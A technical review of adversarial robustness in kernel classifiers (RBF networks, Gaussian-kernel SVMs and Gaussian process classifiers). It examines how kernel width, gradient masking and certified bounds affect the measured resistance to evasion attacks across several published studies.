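The RBF network's average confidence on clean images was 60.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues called such networks "naturally immune to adversarial examples", meaning that their confidence is low when an attack fools them. The RBF network also had low confidence on images of random noise, never giving any digit a probability above 0.5, while the maxout network exceeded 0.5 on 98% of the images.

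An error rate of 55.4% is not immunity in the usual sense. Low confidence helps only if the system rejects uncertain inputs, and an attacker who knows that would look for confident mistakes, which the one-step method isn't designed to find. Han and Rubinstein later used up to 30 steps of gradient descent to attack a different RBF network, with 600 units, and fooled it 79.9% of the time.

RBF units respond only near their centres, so they generalise poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues built deeper models with enough of this behaviour to resist attacks, but all of them had a high training error.

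### Advice to widen the kernel

SVMs with Gaussian kernels are much easier to train than deep RBF networks, and they were already in use in security software. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) had shown that attackers could evade SVMs in real security applications. Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*, looked for settings that would make evasion harder without increasing the computation needed for training. They recommended choosing the kernel to suit the attack, penalising errors on the two classes unequally, and adjusting the kernel's parameters.

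The reasoning appears in Russu's doctoral thesis, *Secure Machine Learning against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2017). Suppose malicious files have the label +1 and legitimate files −1. As described earlier, the sign of the offset b determines the label far from the training data. If b is negative, malware can evade detection by looking unlike any known malware. If b is positive, malware has to resemble a legitimate file, which is usually harder. Russu therefore favours classifiers that enclose the legitimate class and treat everything else as malicious.

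The thesis also gives an upper bound on how far a change from x to x′ can lower the score:

Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) (1 − exp(−γd))

In this formula, d is the squared l2 distance between x and x′ for a Gaussian kernel, and the l1 distance for the thesis's version of the Laplacian kernel. A smaller γ shrinks the last factor, so Russu suggests widening the kernel by reducing γ.

The bound fails when some coefficients are negative, as they are for legitimate support vectors. Suppose a malicious training point at 0 has a coefficient of 1, a legitimate one at 1 has a coefficient of −1, the kernel value between them is k, and there is no offset. Moving an input from the first point to the second lowers its score from 1 − k to k − 1, a drop of 2(1 − k). The formula gives a maximum drop of only (1 − k)², which is always smaller. It accounts for an attacker who moves away from known malware but not for one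 who also moves towards legitimate files. Even with a correct bound, we would have to compare the drop with the starting score, which also changes with γ.

Russu's experiment on malicious PDF files used Laplacian kernels, 5,000 training files and an attacker who changed a growing number of features. Unequal error penalties and unequal kernel widths for the two classes both improved detection under attack, and unequal penalties helped more. This is evidence for tuning an SVM with the attack in mind, but not for the advice to widen a Gaussian kernel, which the experiment didn't test directly.

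### Attack success falls as the kernel narrows

Han and Rubinstein recommended nearly the opposite. They trained Gaussian-kernel SVMs on MNIST (the standard set of handwritten digits), USPS (a smaller set of digits scanned from envelopes) and Spambase (emails described by 57 features).

The attack followed the gradient of the SVM's score downhill. On greyscale images, step t changed the most affected pixel by between 5√t and 10√t brightness levels and the other pixels by less. An attack counted as successful if the label changed within 30 steps, because after that the changes became obvious to a person.

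The table shows the results for SVMs trained to tell 3s from 4s on MNIST.

| γ | Kernel width σ | Ordinary accuracy | Success, 3 to 4 | Success, 4 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.1 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.025 | 4.5 | 99.7% | 94.5% | 100% |
| 0.035 | 3.8 | 99.6% | 76.0% | 98.1% |
| 0.05 | 3.2 | 99.5% | 53.4% | 82.5% |
| 0.125 | 2.0 | 99.5% | 14.8% | 11.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 99.8% | 5.3% | 1.6% |

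One flaw in the comparison is that C was 10 in the last row and 10,000 in all the others. Han and Rubinstein report that C had much less effect on attack success than γ did, and most of the drop happened while C was fixed. There is also a theoretical reason to expect C to have little effect, because no coefficient exceeds 2 in Keerthi and Lin's narrow-kernel limit, so capping the coefficients at 10 or at 10,000 gives the same classifier.

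Success rates fell similarly for other pairs of digits, sometimes very sharply. The rate for turning 1s into 2s fell from 90.1% at γ = 0.1 to 36.3% at γ = 0.125. On USPS, the rate for turning 0s into 1s fell from 100% at γ = 0.001 to 3.6% at γ = 0.1. Han and Rubinstein call this a phase transition and say it occurred in every case. That description fits Spambase less well, because success at disguising spam fell from 41.8% to 13.3% while γ rose 500-fold, with most of the decline at the upper end of that range.

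By contrast, the attack succeeded on all the linear SVMs, and it needed smaller changes when regularisation was weaker. When C was raised from 1,000 to 5,000, the average l1 change needed to have a 4 classified as a 3 fell from 32.8 to 25.9.

The effect of kernel width looked smaller when Han and Rubinstein limited the size of the changes. They repeated some of the tests with an l1 budget of 39.2, which is 5% of the brightness range per pixel on average, and an l-infinity budget of 0.3. The success rate for turning 3s into 4s was then 34.5% at γ = 0.01 and 12.5% at γ = 0.125, compared with 100% and 14.8% before. Many of the successful attacks on wide kernels had therefore needed large changes. The success rate for turning 5s into 7s even rose slightly, from 24.2% at γ = 0.05 to 25.7% at γ = 0.1.

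The attack's success also depended on its direction. At γ = 0.05 on MNIST, it made the SVM classify every 1 as a 2 but only 17% of 2s as 1s. On USPS at γ = 0.01, it made the SVM classify every 1 as a 0 but only 25.3% of 0s as 1s. Handwritten 1s vary little, so the SVM may enclose them tightly and assign the surrounding space to the other digit. If so, an attack that only moves away from the training data would succeed on 1s and fail on the other digit, as in Russu's account of malware. Han and Rubinstein don't report the offsets that would confirm this.

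### Distance between opposing support vectors

Han and Rubinstein attribute the drop to the effect described earlier, in which a gradient attack gets stuck when the gap between opposing support vectors is larger than the kernel width. They used this idea to predict vulnerability without running an attack. For each support vector of one class, they found the distance to the nearest support vector of the other class, then calculated the share of these distances that were no greater than 2/√γ, or about 2.8σ. At the midpoint between two support vectors exactly that far apart, each kernel function has e⁻¹, or 37%, of its peak value. If they are twice as far apart, it has only e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, so there is little gradient for the attack to follow.

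For turning 3s into 4s, the predictor's value fell from 100% at γ = 0.01 to 61.7% at γ = 0.05 and 0.3% at γ = 0.125. The attack's success rates at the same values of γ were 100%, 53.4% and 14.8%. The two agreed much less in other cases. For turning 1s into 0s on USPS at γ = 0.06, the predictor's value was 98.3%, but the attack succeeded only 8% of the time.

A correlation across values of γ is also weak evidence for the explanation. The threshold 2/√γ shrinks as γ rises, so the predictor would tend to fall even if the support vectors did not move. A stronger test would compare models with the same γ but different gaps.

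As γ falls from 0.5, support vectors of opposite classes unexpectedly get further apart and then closer together. A likely reason is that a very narrow kernel makes almost every training point a support vector, so the nearest support vector of the other class is the nearest training point of that class. As the kernel widens, many points stop being support vectors, and the remaining ones are further apart. At still larger widths, only points near the boundary remain, and these are close to the other class.

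The gap at γ = 0.5 was smaller than at some lower values of γ where the attack worked better, so a wide gap can't by itself explain the attack's failure. Han and Rubinstein's account relies on the gap relative to the kernel width. This relative gap describes how hard the search is for a gradient attack, not how far an input is from the boundary.

### Following the ratio of two scores

If the attack was failing because it only moved inputs away from their own class, an attack that also took account of the other class should do better. In a ten-class SVM, each digit has its own score and the highest score wins. Han and Rubinstein replaced the top score f₁ in the attack's objective with the ratio f₁/f₂, where f₂ is the second-highest score. The gradient of this ratio is

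∇(f₁/f₂) = (f₁/f₂) × (∇f₁/f₁ − ∇f₂/f₂)

When both scores are positive, this points in the same direction as the gradient of log f₁ − log f₂. It is the same remedy as comparing logarithms in the example with two training points.

Suppose the two scores are 0.01 and 0.0001, and their gradients have lengths of 0.1 and 0.001. If the attack subtracts one score from the other, the second gradient, which is a hundred times smaller, barely affects the direction of the step. Dividing each gradient by its score gives both a length of 10, so the attack moves towards the second class as strongly as it moves away from the first. Han and Rubinstein therefore argue that minimising the difference f₁ − f₂ would not fix the original attack.

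They tested the ratio attack on ten-class SVMs with γ = 0.5, again allowing 30 steps.

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Success, gradient descent | Success, ratio attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | about 95% | about 24% | 100% |
| USPS | 95.0% | 38.2% | 71.2% |

On MNIST, the ratio attack succeeded on all five SVMs, each trained on a separate set of 10,000 images. It also succeeded at every value of γ tested, from 0.01 to 10.

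The size of the changes matters as much as the success rate, because replacing the whole image would fool any classifier. The average l1 change on the five MNIST models was between 17.4 and 18.1, or about 2.3% of the brightness range per pixel. For the same attack on linear SVMs, it was between 19.3 and 20.9. The comparison is only rough because the attack does not look for the smallest possible change, but it gives no evidence that the narrow kernel was more robust than a linear classifier.

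Transfer attacks also point to gradient masking. Han and Rubinstein used the ratio attack to build adversarial examples on one of the five SVMs, then tried them on the others. These examples succeeded between 65% and 72% of the time, although the attack never used the target's gradients. Plain gradient descent, with full access to those gradients, succeeded about 24% of the time. Carlini and colleagues treat a black-box attack outperforming a white-box one as strong evidence of masking.

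### How much of the protection was real

On ten-class MNIST, about 76% of gradient descent attacks failed, but only because the search was poor. The ratio attack succeeded on every input with changes of a similar average size.

The two-class results are harder to judge because the ratio attack can't be used on them. The second class's score is the negative of the first, so the ratio is always −1. The fall from 100% to 5.3% for 3s and 4s was therefore measured only with the original, weaker attack. But even the lower limits on that attack's step sizes add up to about 560 brightness levels over 30 steps, more than twice the range from black to white. An l-infinity budget that large contains every possible image, including genuine 4s, so when the attack failed, it had missed adversarial examples that must have existed within the budget. Athalye and colleagues list such failures at large budgets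 among their warning signs.

That argument does not show whether narrow kernels protect against small changes. The tests with stricter budgets are more relevant, but they used the same faulty search.

On USPS, the ratio attack reduced the share of surviving inputs from 61.8% to 28.8%, so masking accounts for at least half of the original resistance. The remaining 28.8% is unexplained. Han and Rubinstein found that the second-highest score was always negative on this model. The formula gives bad directions in that case, because a step that lowers f₁/f₂ raises both scores, and the attack works only if the second rises faster than the first.

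The researchers suggest that the USPS result fits their view that a wider gap between classes makes a model more robust. But when an attack has a known fault, its failures are weak evidence of robustness. In a related MNIST test, the attacker had to turn each digit into a chosen one, and attempts to produce a 0 usually failed because the score for 0 was always negative. The success rate doubled when the researchers first turned the digit into a 6 and then turned the 6 into a 0, so many of the direct attacks had failed even though adversarial examples existed.

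A simple check on USPS would be to move each surviving input in a straight line towards a correctly classified training image of another digit. The predicted label must change somewhere along the line, and the distance to that point is an upper bound on the input's robustness that requires no gradients.

Some Gaussian-kernel SVMs have robustness that masking can't explain. *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019) describes a tool that calculates limits on an SVM's scores over every allowed l-infinity change, and certifies an input only if no change can alter its label. On MNIST, the Gaussian kernel gave more certified inputs than linear or polynomial kernels. The tool's limits are exact for a linear SVM that separates two digits but can be too pessimistic for a Gaussian one, so the Gaussian kernel's lead over the linear kernel is unlikely to come from the method. The comparison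 was between types of kernel, so it doesn't show whether a narrower Gaussian is more robust than a wider one.

Han and Rubinstein write that "we are not suggesting larger γ induces robustness". They claim only that gradient descent becomes much less successful once γ passes a threshold, and that raising γ further brings little benefit. Their results support this more limited claim. Testing whether a narrower kernel also moves the boundary away from the data requires stronger attacks at every width. Yadav and colleagues ran such tests in 2026 and still found that narrower kernels were more robust.

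## Robustness measured across a range of kernel widths

Three research groups have compared how classifiers with different kernel widths perform under attack. Narrow kernels did better in some tests and wide kernels in others. Two of the groups used Gaussian process classifiers, which have the same kind of score function but derive it differently.

### Gaussian process classification

A Gaussian process classifier treats the score function as random. Before training, the scores at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution with mean zero. The kernel gives the covariance between the scores at two inputs, so similar inputs tend to get similar scores. A logistic function converts each score into a probability of the positive class.

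Training updates this distribution to fit the labels. The update cannot be computed exactly for class labels, so both groups used the Laplace approximation (unrelated to the Laplacian kernel), which replaces the updated distribution with a normal one centred on its peak. The average score then has the usual form, Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), and returns to zero far from the training data, giving a probability of one half. Researchers in this field usually call the kernel width the length scale.

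### Transferred attacks on narrow and wide kernels

In *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process*, Grosse, Smith and Backes (2018) trained a narrow and a wide Gaussian kernel on each of eight two-class tasks. Two tasks used malware, two handwritten digits, two house-number digits, one spam and one forged banknotes. The researchers chose widths that gave similar accuracy on unaltered inputs. On spam, for example, widths of 0.3 and 5 gave 91.7% and 90.2%. The largest difference was on handwritten 3s and 8s, where the narrow kernel reached 93.4% and the wide one 97.1%.

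The researchers expected wide kernels to be more robust, because a flatter score function needs a larger input change to produce the same change in score. To test this, they built adversarial examples on neural networks, linear SVMs and substitute Gaussian process classifiers, then transferred them to the targets.

The narrow kernels classified more of these examples correctly overall. Their advantage was clearest against one-step attacks that changed every feature by more than 0.01. The wide kernels did better against highly optimised attacks, such as Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the substitute model. (The caption of the main plot gives the opposite direction, and the printed kernel formula would make a short length scale mean a wide kernel. The text is consistent on both points, and the explanation that follows fits only the text.)

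Grosse and colleagues illustrate the difference with two interlocking crescents of data and two kernels whose widths differ by a factor of 12. The wide kernel gives confident labels far outside the crescents, so an input moved in one large step can overshoot the other class and still be misclassified. The narrow kernel produces an irregular boundary that bends around individual training points, and an attack that takes a series of small steps can find a place where the boundary is close to the input.

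The use of transferred examples may also contribute. An attack that minimises the change stops just beyond the substitute's boundary, so its success on the target depends on how closely the two boundaries agree there. An attacker with full access to the narrow-kernel model could search for its weak points directly and would use whichever attack worked best, so the model's greater robustness to one-step attacks would offer little protection.

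### Rejecting inputs far from the data

In a second test, Grosse and colleagues let the classifiers reject any input with a score of zero, which indicates that the input is far from all the training data. This had no effect on the wide kernels. With narrow kernels, it either helped or made no difference, except in two cases from Hidost, one of the malware datasets. In those cases, forcing a label had happened to favour the much larger of the dataset's two classes.

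Luck of this kind had also affected the earlier comparison. In many of the cases where the wide kernel had done better, a default label had happened to be correct, and these cases disappeared once the classifiers could reject inputs.

Rejection can harm ordinary users by lowering accuracy on unaltered inputs. On Drebin, a dataset of Android malware, adding the option to reject lowered the narrow kernel's accuracy on these inputs from 94% to 54.4% but left the wide kernel's at 94.8%. The narrow kernel probably rejected many ordinary apps because they too were more than a few kernel widths from any training example.

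The same trade-off appears in a proof by Grosse and colleagues about a classifier that labels an input only if it lies within a fixed distance of a training point, and rejects everything else. If the regions around training points don't overlap, an attacker can change a label only by moving the input within that distance of a training point of another class, and they count the result as a genuine member of that class. A Gaussian process with a very narrow kernel and a rejection rule behaves this way. But no training point then influences the score at any other, so the model has learned nothing beyond its training set. They prove that any generalisation requires labelling inputs outside these regions, where adversarial examples become possible.

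### A guarantee for every possible input

*Adversarial vulnerability bounds for Gaussian process classification* (Smith, Grosse and colleagues, 2023) calculates a lower bound on the number of features, such as pixels, that an attacker must change to succeed. The bound applies to l0 attacks, which change a small number of features but can set each one to any value in its allowed range. It holds for any starting point in the input space.

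An attack counts as successful only if it turns a confident correct label into a confident wrong one. The score has to move from the 5th percentile of the training points' scores to the 95th, or the other way. The criterion uses percentiles instead of fixed probability thresholds because strong regularisation can shrink the scores until no input reaches a fixed threshold, which would make the classifier look perfectly robust.

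The algorithm considers one feature d at a time and asks how much changing it could raise the score. For a Gaussian kernel, the influence of training point i splits into two factors:

k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ(x_d − xᵢ_d)²) × gᵢ

Here gᵢ depends only on the other features, which stay fixed while feature d changes. For each training point separately, the algorithm finds the start and end values of feature d that raise αᵢ exp(−γ(x_d − xᵢ_d)²) the most, and calls that rise βᵢ. Changing feature d can then raise the whole score by at most the largest possible value of

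Σᵢ βᵢgᵢ

The algorithm looks for this maximum on a grid and raises the result slightly, because the true peak may lie between grid points. A full grid is impossible for images, so it first projects the training points onto the few directions in which they vary the most. Projection can only bring points closer together, so with positive weights it can't lower the peak. (The algorithm merges negative weights with nearby positive ones beforehand.)

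The last step is to sort the features' limits from largest to smallest and add them up until the total reaches the gap between the two percentiles. On an artificial dataset with eight features, the gap was 0.321 and the largest limit for a single feature was 0.220, so an attacker has to change at least two features. A brute-force search found a change to one feature that closes the gap by 0.144, so the true maximum for a single feature lies between 0.144 and 0.220.

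### Results for handwritten zeros and ones

Smith and colleagues applied the algorithm to full-size images of handwritten 0s and 1s, using 475 of the 784 pixels. They summarised the 1,000 training images with four representative inputs, called inducing points. The last column of the table divides the score gap by the number of pixels, which gives roughly the average limit per pixel.

| Kernel width | Accuracy | Score gap | Pixels an attacker must change | Gap per pixel |
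|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 90.5% | 12.5 | at least 15 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 100% | 4.9 | at least 76 | 0.065 |
| 21.5 | 100% | 3.5 | at least 44 | 0.080 |
| 46.4 | 99.0% | 2.5 | at least 58 | 0.044 |

The guarantee is weakest for the narrowest kernel and strongest at a width of 10. It falls at 21.5, then partly recovers at larger widths. The score gap shrinks steadily as the kernel widens, so the dip comes from the per-pixel limits, which are higher at 21.5 than at 10.

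The classifier with a width of 21.5 isn't necessarily easier to fool than the one with a width of 10. A guarantee of at least 44 pixels is compatible with a true minimum of 44 or 100. If the algorithm underestimates the true minimum by different amounts at different widths, the guarantee can go up and down even while the true minimum rises steadily.

The algorithm can underestimate robustness partly because it chooses the best start and end values separately for each training point, although a real change has only one start and one end. Suppose four training points with coefficients of 1 are so far apart along feature d that their kernel functions barely overlap. Changing this feature can raise the score by about 1, but the simple version of the algorithm adds up four separate rises and gives a limit of 4. Smith and colleagues reduce the problem by dividing the feature's range into slices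 and bounding each possible path through them. In their example, using three slices lowers the limit for a path from the first slice to the last to less than 1.5.

Coefficients of opposite sign cause a similar error. If two training points lie very close together and have coefficients of 10 and −9, moving a distant input to them raises the score by 1. Without slices, the algorithm counts a rise of 10 from approaching the first point and 9 from leaving the second, or 19 in total. Wide kernels often produce large coefficients that nearly cancel, as in the earlier example with three alternating labels, so the size of this error probably depends on the width.

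### How tight the guarantee is

The guarantee can change while the classifier stays the same. Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, an earlier version of the same work, varied the number of slices for a classifier of credit applications. An attacker was guaranteed to have to change at least one feature with up to four slices, and at least two features with six or more.

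The number of inducing points had a much larger effect. With four inducing points, the limit for the most influential credit feature was 1.88 and the score gap was 2.13. With ten, accuracy rose only from 80% to 82%, but the limit rose to 70.8 while the gap fell to 1.33. Smith and colleagues point out that more inducing points make the bound looser and also make the score function steeper, so the looser bound explains only part of the jump. A guarantee obtained with four inducing points may therefore not carry over to a model with more of them.

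They also attacked a model with a kernel width of 4 that distinguished 0s from 1s. A standard method that sets the pixels with the largest gradients to extreme values often failed, because it moved images away from the training data and the score then returned towards zero. A modified attack chose each pixel by its gradient, then searched that pixel's whole range. It found images that were misclassified after only five pixels changed. At least three changes were guaranteed to be necessary, so the true minimum was between three and five. The guarantee was fairly tight for that model, but a comparison at one width doesn't show whether the dip at 21.5 is real.

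### A narrow kernel on the banknote data

Smith and colleagues found that wider kernels gave stronger guarantees on most of the datasets. For credit applications, the best guarantee was three features, compared with one for logistic regression. For spam, neither method could rule out a confident mistake after a single change.

The data on forged banknotes were an exception. Each banknote has four measurements, and at some kernel widths an attacker had to change at least two of them. The narrowest kernel was accurate and gave a stronger robustness guarantee than kernels of intermediate width. Smith and colleagues suggest that a very wide kernel behaves much like logistic regression, while the robustness of a very narrow one depends on where the training data lie.

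Requiring mistakes to be confident may also have helped the narrow kernel. Suppose a training point at (0, 0) has a coefficient of 1 and another at (1, 0.2) has a coefficient of −1. An attacker starts at the first point and changes only the first coordinate, from 0 to 1.

| γ | Score after the attack | Score at the opposing training point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.59 | −0.65 |
| 100 | −0.02 | −1.00 |

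The label changes in both cases. With the wide kernel, the model is almost as confident in the wrong answer as it is in its answer at the opposing point. With the narrow kernel, the input ends up 0.2 from that point, almost three kernel widths away, and the score is close to zero. Both classifiers fail after one change by the ordinary definition of an adversarial example, but the narrow-kernel classifier resists the attack if only confident mistakes count. Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that RBF networks are immune relied on the same distinction.

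### Kernel machines under white-box attacks

Yadav and colleagues ran a much larger set of experiments in 2026. They used three tabular datasets and five image datasets, which were FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), QMNIST (an extended version of the MNIST digits), SVHN and CIFAR-10.

They trained kernel models with three losses: squared error (kernel ridge regression), hinge loss (SVMs) and logistic loss (kernel logistic regression). The kernels came from the Matérn family, which has a smoothness parameter ν as well as a width. The Laplacian kernel has ν = 1/2, and the Gaussian is the limit as ν goes to infinity. For the main comparisons, they ran 100 steps of PGD and AutoPGD, a version of PGD from AutoAttack that adapts its step size, and reported the lower of the two robust accuracies.

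The paper tests the effect of kernel width separately, using kernel ridge regression with a fixed ridge penalty. Narrower Laplacian kernels were often less accurate on clean images but generally more robust as the perturbation budget grew, so the best width depended on the budget. For the Gaussian kernel, the relationship was less regular and differed more between datasets. The paper's summary that "a lower length scale increases robustness" fits the Laplacian results better than the Gaussian ones.

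A very narrow kernel clearly hurts performance on SVHN. The narrowest Gaussian kernel that Yadav and colleagues tried, with a width of 0.05, had a clean accuracy of 62.6% and a robust accuracy of 34.4% at 8/255. They also trained a recursive feature machine of the same width, which rescales the inputs to emphasise the features that most affect its predictions. Its clean accuracy was 82.5%, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 was only 21.3%. The plain kernel was more robust at every perturbation budget from 4/255 upwards.

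### Reasons to doubt the Gaussian results

The tests across widths used only PGD, which can fail on narrow Gaussian kernels, possibly because very small kernel values are rounded to zero. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a Gaussian kernel of width 0.05 falls below about 10⁻⁴⁵ at a distance of 0.72, and single precision stores values that small as zero. A budget of 8/255 lets an attacker move an SVHN image, which has 3,072 values, by an l2 distance of up to 1.74. The gradient that PGD follows could therefore be exactly zero over much of the allowed region. Whether this happened depends on the precision and image scaling that Yadav and colleagues used. A Laplacian kernel is much less prone to this problem because its value at the same width and distance is about 6 × 10⁻⁷.

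Even a non-zero gradient can point the wrong way. All the attacks in the study were designed to raise the cross-entropy loss. If all ten class scores are close to zero, the model gives each class a probability of about 10%, so the loss gradient weights the correct class's score by about −0.9 and each rival's by only about 0.1. The attack therefore mostly moves the image away from its own class. Gradient descent went wrong in the same way in Han and Rubinstein's experiments on SVMs.

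Yadav and colleagues compared PGD with the gradient-free attack SPSA and found no sign of gradient masking in their tuned kernel machines. But SPSA estimates the gradient of the same loss, so a misleading gradient would misdirect both attacks. The researchers acknowledge that attacks designed for neural networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines, but consider this unlikely because a kernel machine's loss should be smooth. The earlier example with two Gaussian bumps shows that this can happen even when the loss is smooth.

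### Smoothness and the ridge penalty

Yadav and colleagues studied smoothness by trying four values of ν while holding the width and ridge penalty fixed. On SVHN, KMNIST and QMNIST, robust accuracy fell as the kernel became smoother, but there was no clear pattern on FashionMNIST.

At the same σ, the Laplacian kernel extends further than the Gaussian. At a distance of 4σ, the Laplacian has a value of 0.018 and the Gaussian 0.0003, so distant training points have much more influence with the Laplacian. The experiment therefore changed the shape of the peak and the length of the tail together. The training loss also matters, because with logistic loss the Gaussian kernel was more robust overall than the Laplacian.

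The ridge penalty mattered less than the width. In tests with a Laplacian kernel of fixed width, small and moderate penalties made little difference. Larger ones improved robustness to big perturbations on FashionMNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST, with some loss of clean accuracy, but gave no consistent benefit on SVHN. The theory predicts a weak effect for a narrow kernel, where the penalty mostly multiplies every score by the same constant.

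### Comparison with neural networks

Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are naturally more robust than neural networks. The table gives percentage accuracy under PGD for models trained without adversarial examples. LeNet is a small convolutional network and WideResNet is a much larger one.

| Model | FashionMNIST, clean | FashionMNIST, 8/255 | KMNIST, clean | KMNIST, 8/255 | KMNIST, 20/255 |
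|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, Laplacian kernel | 90.3 | 66.3 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 69.5 |
| SVM, Laplacian kernel | 90.0 | 69.1 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 |
| SVM, Gaussian kernel | 89.6 | 50.7 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 |
| Logistic regression, Laplacian kernel | 88.2 | 73.0 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 |
| LeNet | 90.5 | 26.9 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 |
| WideResNet | 93.6 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 |

On FashionMNIST, every kernel model was far more robust than either network. On KMNIST, both networks did better than all four kernel models at a budget of 8/255, but three of the kernel models overtook them at 20/255.

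On KMNIST, Gaussian kernel logistic regression had a robust accuracy of 73.4% at a budget of 40/255, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained LeNet. The researchers trained the LeNet for 50 epochs against perturbations of up to 16/255, but the test allowed perturbations 2.5 times as large. A network trained for a budget of 40/255 would be a fairer comparison.

Other kernel models were not as robust. At the same budget, Laplacian kernel logistic regression and Gaussian kernel ridge regression both reached 12.5%. For the Gaussian SVM, the paper gives 16.2% in its text and 3.9% in a table. Only one combination of kernel and loss was therefore unusually robust. Yadav and colleagues tabulate SPSA results for that combination on FashionMNIST and QMNIST, but not on KMNIST.

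The training method may explain part of it. For kernel logistic regression, the researchers tuned the width and the learning rate but did not include a ridge penalty in the search. If all the coefficients start at zero, the first full gradient step gives each training image a coefficient proportional to 0.9 for its own class and −0.1 for each of the other nine, which produces a kernel vote with every training image weighted equally. A model that stops training near this point is strongly regularised. That would fit the lower clean accuracy of Gaussian kernel logistic regression on FashionMNIST, which was 87.0%, behind both networks.

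Yadav and colleagues also estimated the smallest perturbation that would fool a classifier on each image by repeatedly adjusting the attack budget. For the median image among 423 from KMNIST, fooling kernel logistic regression took a perturbation almost twice as large as fooling the adversarially trained networks did. This measure doesn't depend on a single budget, but it relies on the same kind of gradient attack.

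The advantage also shrinks on harder images. On four of five two-class tasks from CIFAR-10, kernel machines beat fully connected networks by up to 4 percentage points. LeNet was about as robust as the kernel machines to l2 attacks and more robust to l-infinity attacks. On Adult, a tabular income dataset, a fully connected network was clearly more robust than kernel ridge regression. Yadav and colleagues note that they mostly studied simple datasets on which kernel machines can compete with neural networks.

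### Where the effect of width reverses

The ranking of kernel widths reverses most clearly between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Very narrow kernels often do badly on clean inputs, but narrow Laplacian kernels overtake wider ones on several datasets under larger PGD attacks. A stronger attack could move this crossover to a different perturbation budget or remove it, but it would not change the loss of clean accuracy. That loss also appears in Smith and colleagues' results for 0s and 1s, where the narrowest kernel was the least accurate.

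Other reversals depend on the type of attack. Grosse and colleagues found that narrow kernels did better against one-step attacks and wide kernels against optimised ones. They compared only two widths per task, so they could not have detected a peak or a dip at intermediate widths.

How robustness is measured also matters. An attacker who changes 76 pixels of a digit from black to white moves the image an l2 distance of 8.7, often far from any real digit. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows an l2 distance of at most 0.88. Widening the kernel affects scores in the empty space between classes differently from scores close to the data, so Smith and colleagues and Yadav and colleagues could reach opposite conclusions about the same classifier and both be right.

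Kernel widths aren't comparable between datasets either, because distances grow with the number of features. A width of 2 is large for banknotes with four measurements and small for images with 475 pixels. The relevant quantity is the width relative to the distances between training points, particularly those with different labels. None of the three groups organised their comparisons by that ratio, which may partly explain why the best width varied so much between datasets.

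For the Gaussian kernel, these experiments leave open whether the true distance to the decision boundary rises and falls with width. Smith and colleagues' guarantees are too low by unknown amounts, and Yadav and colleagues' attacks may have missed adversarial examples. Running both tests on the same classifiers, with the same definition of a successful attack, would give lower and upper limits on the distance at each width. A reversal would be certain only if the ranges for different widths didn't overlap.

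## Why a classifier can be too small to be robust

Choosing a kernel width or a penalty only selects among the functions that a model can represent. If none of those functions is both accurate and robust, no setting will produce one that is. Linear classifiers have this limitation even on very simple tasks. For larger models, several theorems give a minimum size needed to fit noisy labels with a function that has a gentle slope, but a gentle slope is not the same as robustness to attacks.

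### A task that linear classifiers cannot solve robustly

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) measures robustness as the average l2 distance from an input to the decision boundary. In its main example, each image contains one line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. The vertical-line images are also slightly brighter, because a small amount a is added to each of their pixels and subtracted from each pixel in the horizontal-line images.

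A person would classify the images by the direction of the line. A linear classifier has to use the difference in brightness, because no linear classifier can separate the classes without it. For images of 2 by 2 pixels with a = 0.05, adding up the pixels and comparing the total with 2 classifies every image correctly. But an attacker can reach the boundary by changing each pixel by 0.05, an l2 change of only 0.1.

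No other linear classifier that gets every image right does better. If the classes are equally large, such a classifier's average distance to the boundary is, as Tanay's argument showed, half the distance between the class means μ₊ and μ₋ times the cosine of the tilt. Therefore

average distance ≤ ½‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

In the example, the means differ by 0.1 at each of the four pixels, so the limit is 0.1. Fawzi and colleagues call the distance between the means the distinguishability of the task for linear classifiers. Regularisation can reduce the tilt but can't raise the limit.

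The limit has to loosen when the classifier makes mistakes, because a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust. For a boundary through the origin, errors add 2MR to the limit, where R is the error rate and M is the largest l2 norm of any input. If M is 10, an error rate of 5% adds 1, so the result is informative mainly for very accurate classifiers.

A quadratic classifier can use the direction of the line. One that works on the 2-by-2 images is

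f(x) = (top left − bottom right) × (bottom left − top right)

This equals +1 for both vertical lines and −1 for both horizontal ones, and the brightness cancels out. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to make two diagonally opposite pixels equal, which takes an l2 change of 0.71. That is seven times the linear limit and close to the maximum possible. Images from opposite classes are only 1.43 apart, so if a classifier labels them all correctly, the average change needed to reach its boundary can't exceed 0.714.

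For quadratic classifiers of the form x·Ax, distinguishability depends on the average products of pairs of pixels instead of on the means. If C₊ and C₋ are the matrices of these averages for the two classes, a quadratic classifier that makes no errors satisfies

average distance ≤ 2√(KD)

where D is the sum of the singular values of ½(C₊ − C₋), and K limits how far the largest positive and negative eigenvalues of A can differ in size. In the example K is 1 and D is 1.2, so the limit is about 2.2, three times the distance that the quadratic classifier actually achieves. A higher limit leaves room for robustness but does not guarantee it.

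Fawzi and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples arise because classifiers are too inflexible for the task. This explanation is convincing for the line images, but it doesn't cover the tilted boundaries and mislabelled points described earlier, where the classifier had more flexibility than it needed.

### Fitting balls instead of points

The same question arises for networks that have to fit a large training set. In *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) measure capacity by the VC dimension. This is the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can label the corners of a triangle in every way, but no set of four points allows all 16 labellings.

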